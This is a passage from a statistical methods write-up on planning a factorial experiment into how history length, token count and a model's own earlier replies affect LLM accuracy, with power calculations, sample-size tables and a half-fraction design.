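The averages treat every order equally, but they don't predict what any fix would do. In a long history containing the model's own replies, cutting the extra tokens would recover 12 points rather than 7, and replacing the replies would recover 20 rather than 15. In a short history with neutral text, adding tokens would lose only 2 points. A share of 7 out of 22 also doesn't mean that tokens caused 32% of the failures, because many failures may need both causes.

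The shares also depend on the levels the experimenter picked. If the long history had 128,000 tokens instead of 32,000, token count's share would probably be larger, even though the model was the same.

Reporting the joint loss separately is more informative. Extra tokens alone lower the score by 2 points, the model's own replies alone lower it by 10, and another 10 points are lost only when both are present. A developer can then see that removing either cause would also remove the joint loss.

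### How many tasks the experiment needs

Suppose we want to detect a 5-point difference between cells 13 and 14, which differ only in the replies. Each task runs once in both cells and is either right or wrong. If 20% of the tasks change outcome, a 5-point loss means that 12.5% get worse with own replies and 7.5% get better. The number of tasks needed is about

n = (1.96 × √p + 0.84 × √(p − d²))² / d²

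where p is the share of tasks that change and d is the difference. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting 80% power, an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real. With p = 0.20 and d = 0.05,

n = (1.96 × 0.447 + 0.84 × 0.444)² / 0.0025 ≈ 625

An interaction compares two such differences, for example the effect of own replies in long histories with their effect in short ones. If the two differences are independent, their variances add up, so an interaction of the same size takes about twice as many tasks:

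| Effect to detect | Share of tasks that change | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10-point difference | 20% | 155 |
| 5-point difference | 20% | 625 |
| 5-point difference | 26% | 815 |
| 2.5-point difference | 20% | 2,500 |
| 5-point interaction | 20% | 1,250 |
| 2.5-point interaction | 20% | 5,000 |

The 20% may be too low. When Li and colleagues replaced earlier replies, 498 of 1,924 conversations with right-or-wrong answers changed outcome, or 26%. In Şenol's short math tasks, 39 of 144 pairs did, or 27%. At that rate of change, a study with 48 tasks per model can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. Llama-4 Scout's 10-point loss in Şenol's experiment was not significant, but a study of that size would likely miss a loss that small, so the result isn't evidence that the model is immune.

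The two differences in an interaction may be correlated, since both come from the same tasks. If the model's own replies tend to hurt performance on the same tasks in short and long histories, subtracting one difference from the other cancels part of the variation. At a correlation of 0.5, detecting the 5-point interaction takes only about 625 tasks.

Detecting main effects can take even fewer tasks, because every task contributes eight differences instead of one. If those differences have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, detecting a 5-point main effect takes about 350 tasks. This reduction doesn't apply to comparisons between one particular pair of cells.

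Many tasks can't make up for too few histories. If 625 tasks are split evenly across 25 histories, and results after the same history have a correlation of just 0.05, the tasks carry as much information as 625 / (1 + 24 × 0.05) = 284 independent ones. Testing many effects also raises the number of tasks needed. With five planned tests, the strictest significance threshold under Holm's correction is 0.01, and detecting a 5-point difference then takes about 930 tasks.

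Running 625 tasks in all 16 cells takes 10,000 requests. Half have a history of 4,000 tokens and half have one of 32,000, so the model processes about 180 million tokens of history. Running each request more than once multiplies that total by the number of runs.

Half of the cells would be enough for a smaller first experiment. Cells 2, 3, 5, 8, 9, 12, 14 and 15 include each level of each cause four times, so all four main effects can still be estimated if there are no interactions among three causes. But the interaction between any two causes can't be distinguished from the interaction between the other two. For example, separating the interaction between tokens and own replies from the one between turns and topic requires the other eight cells.
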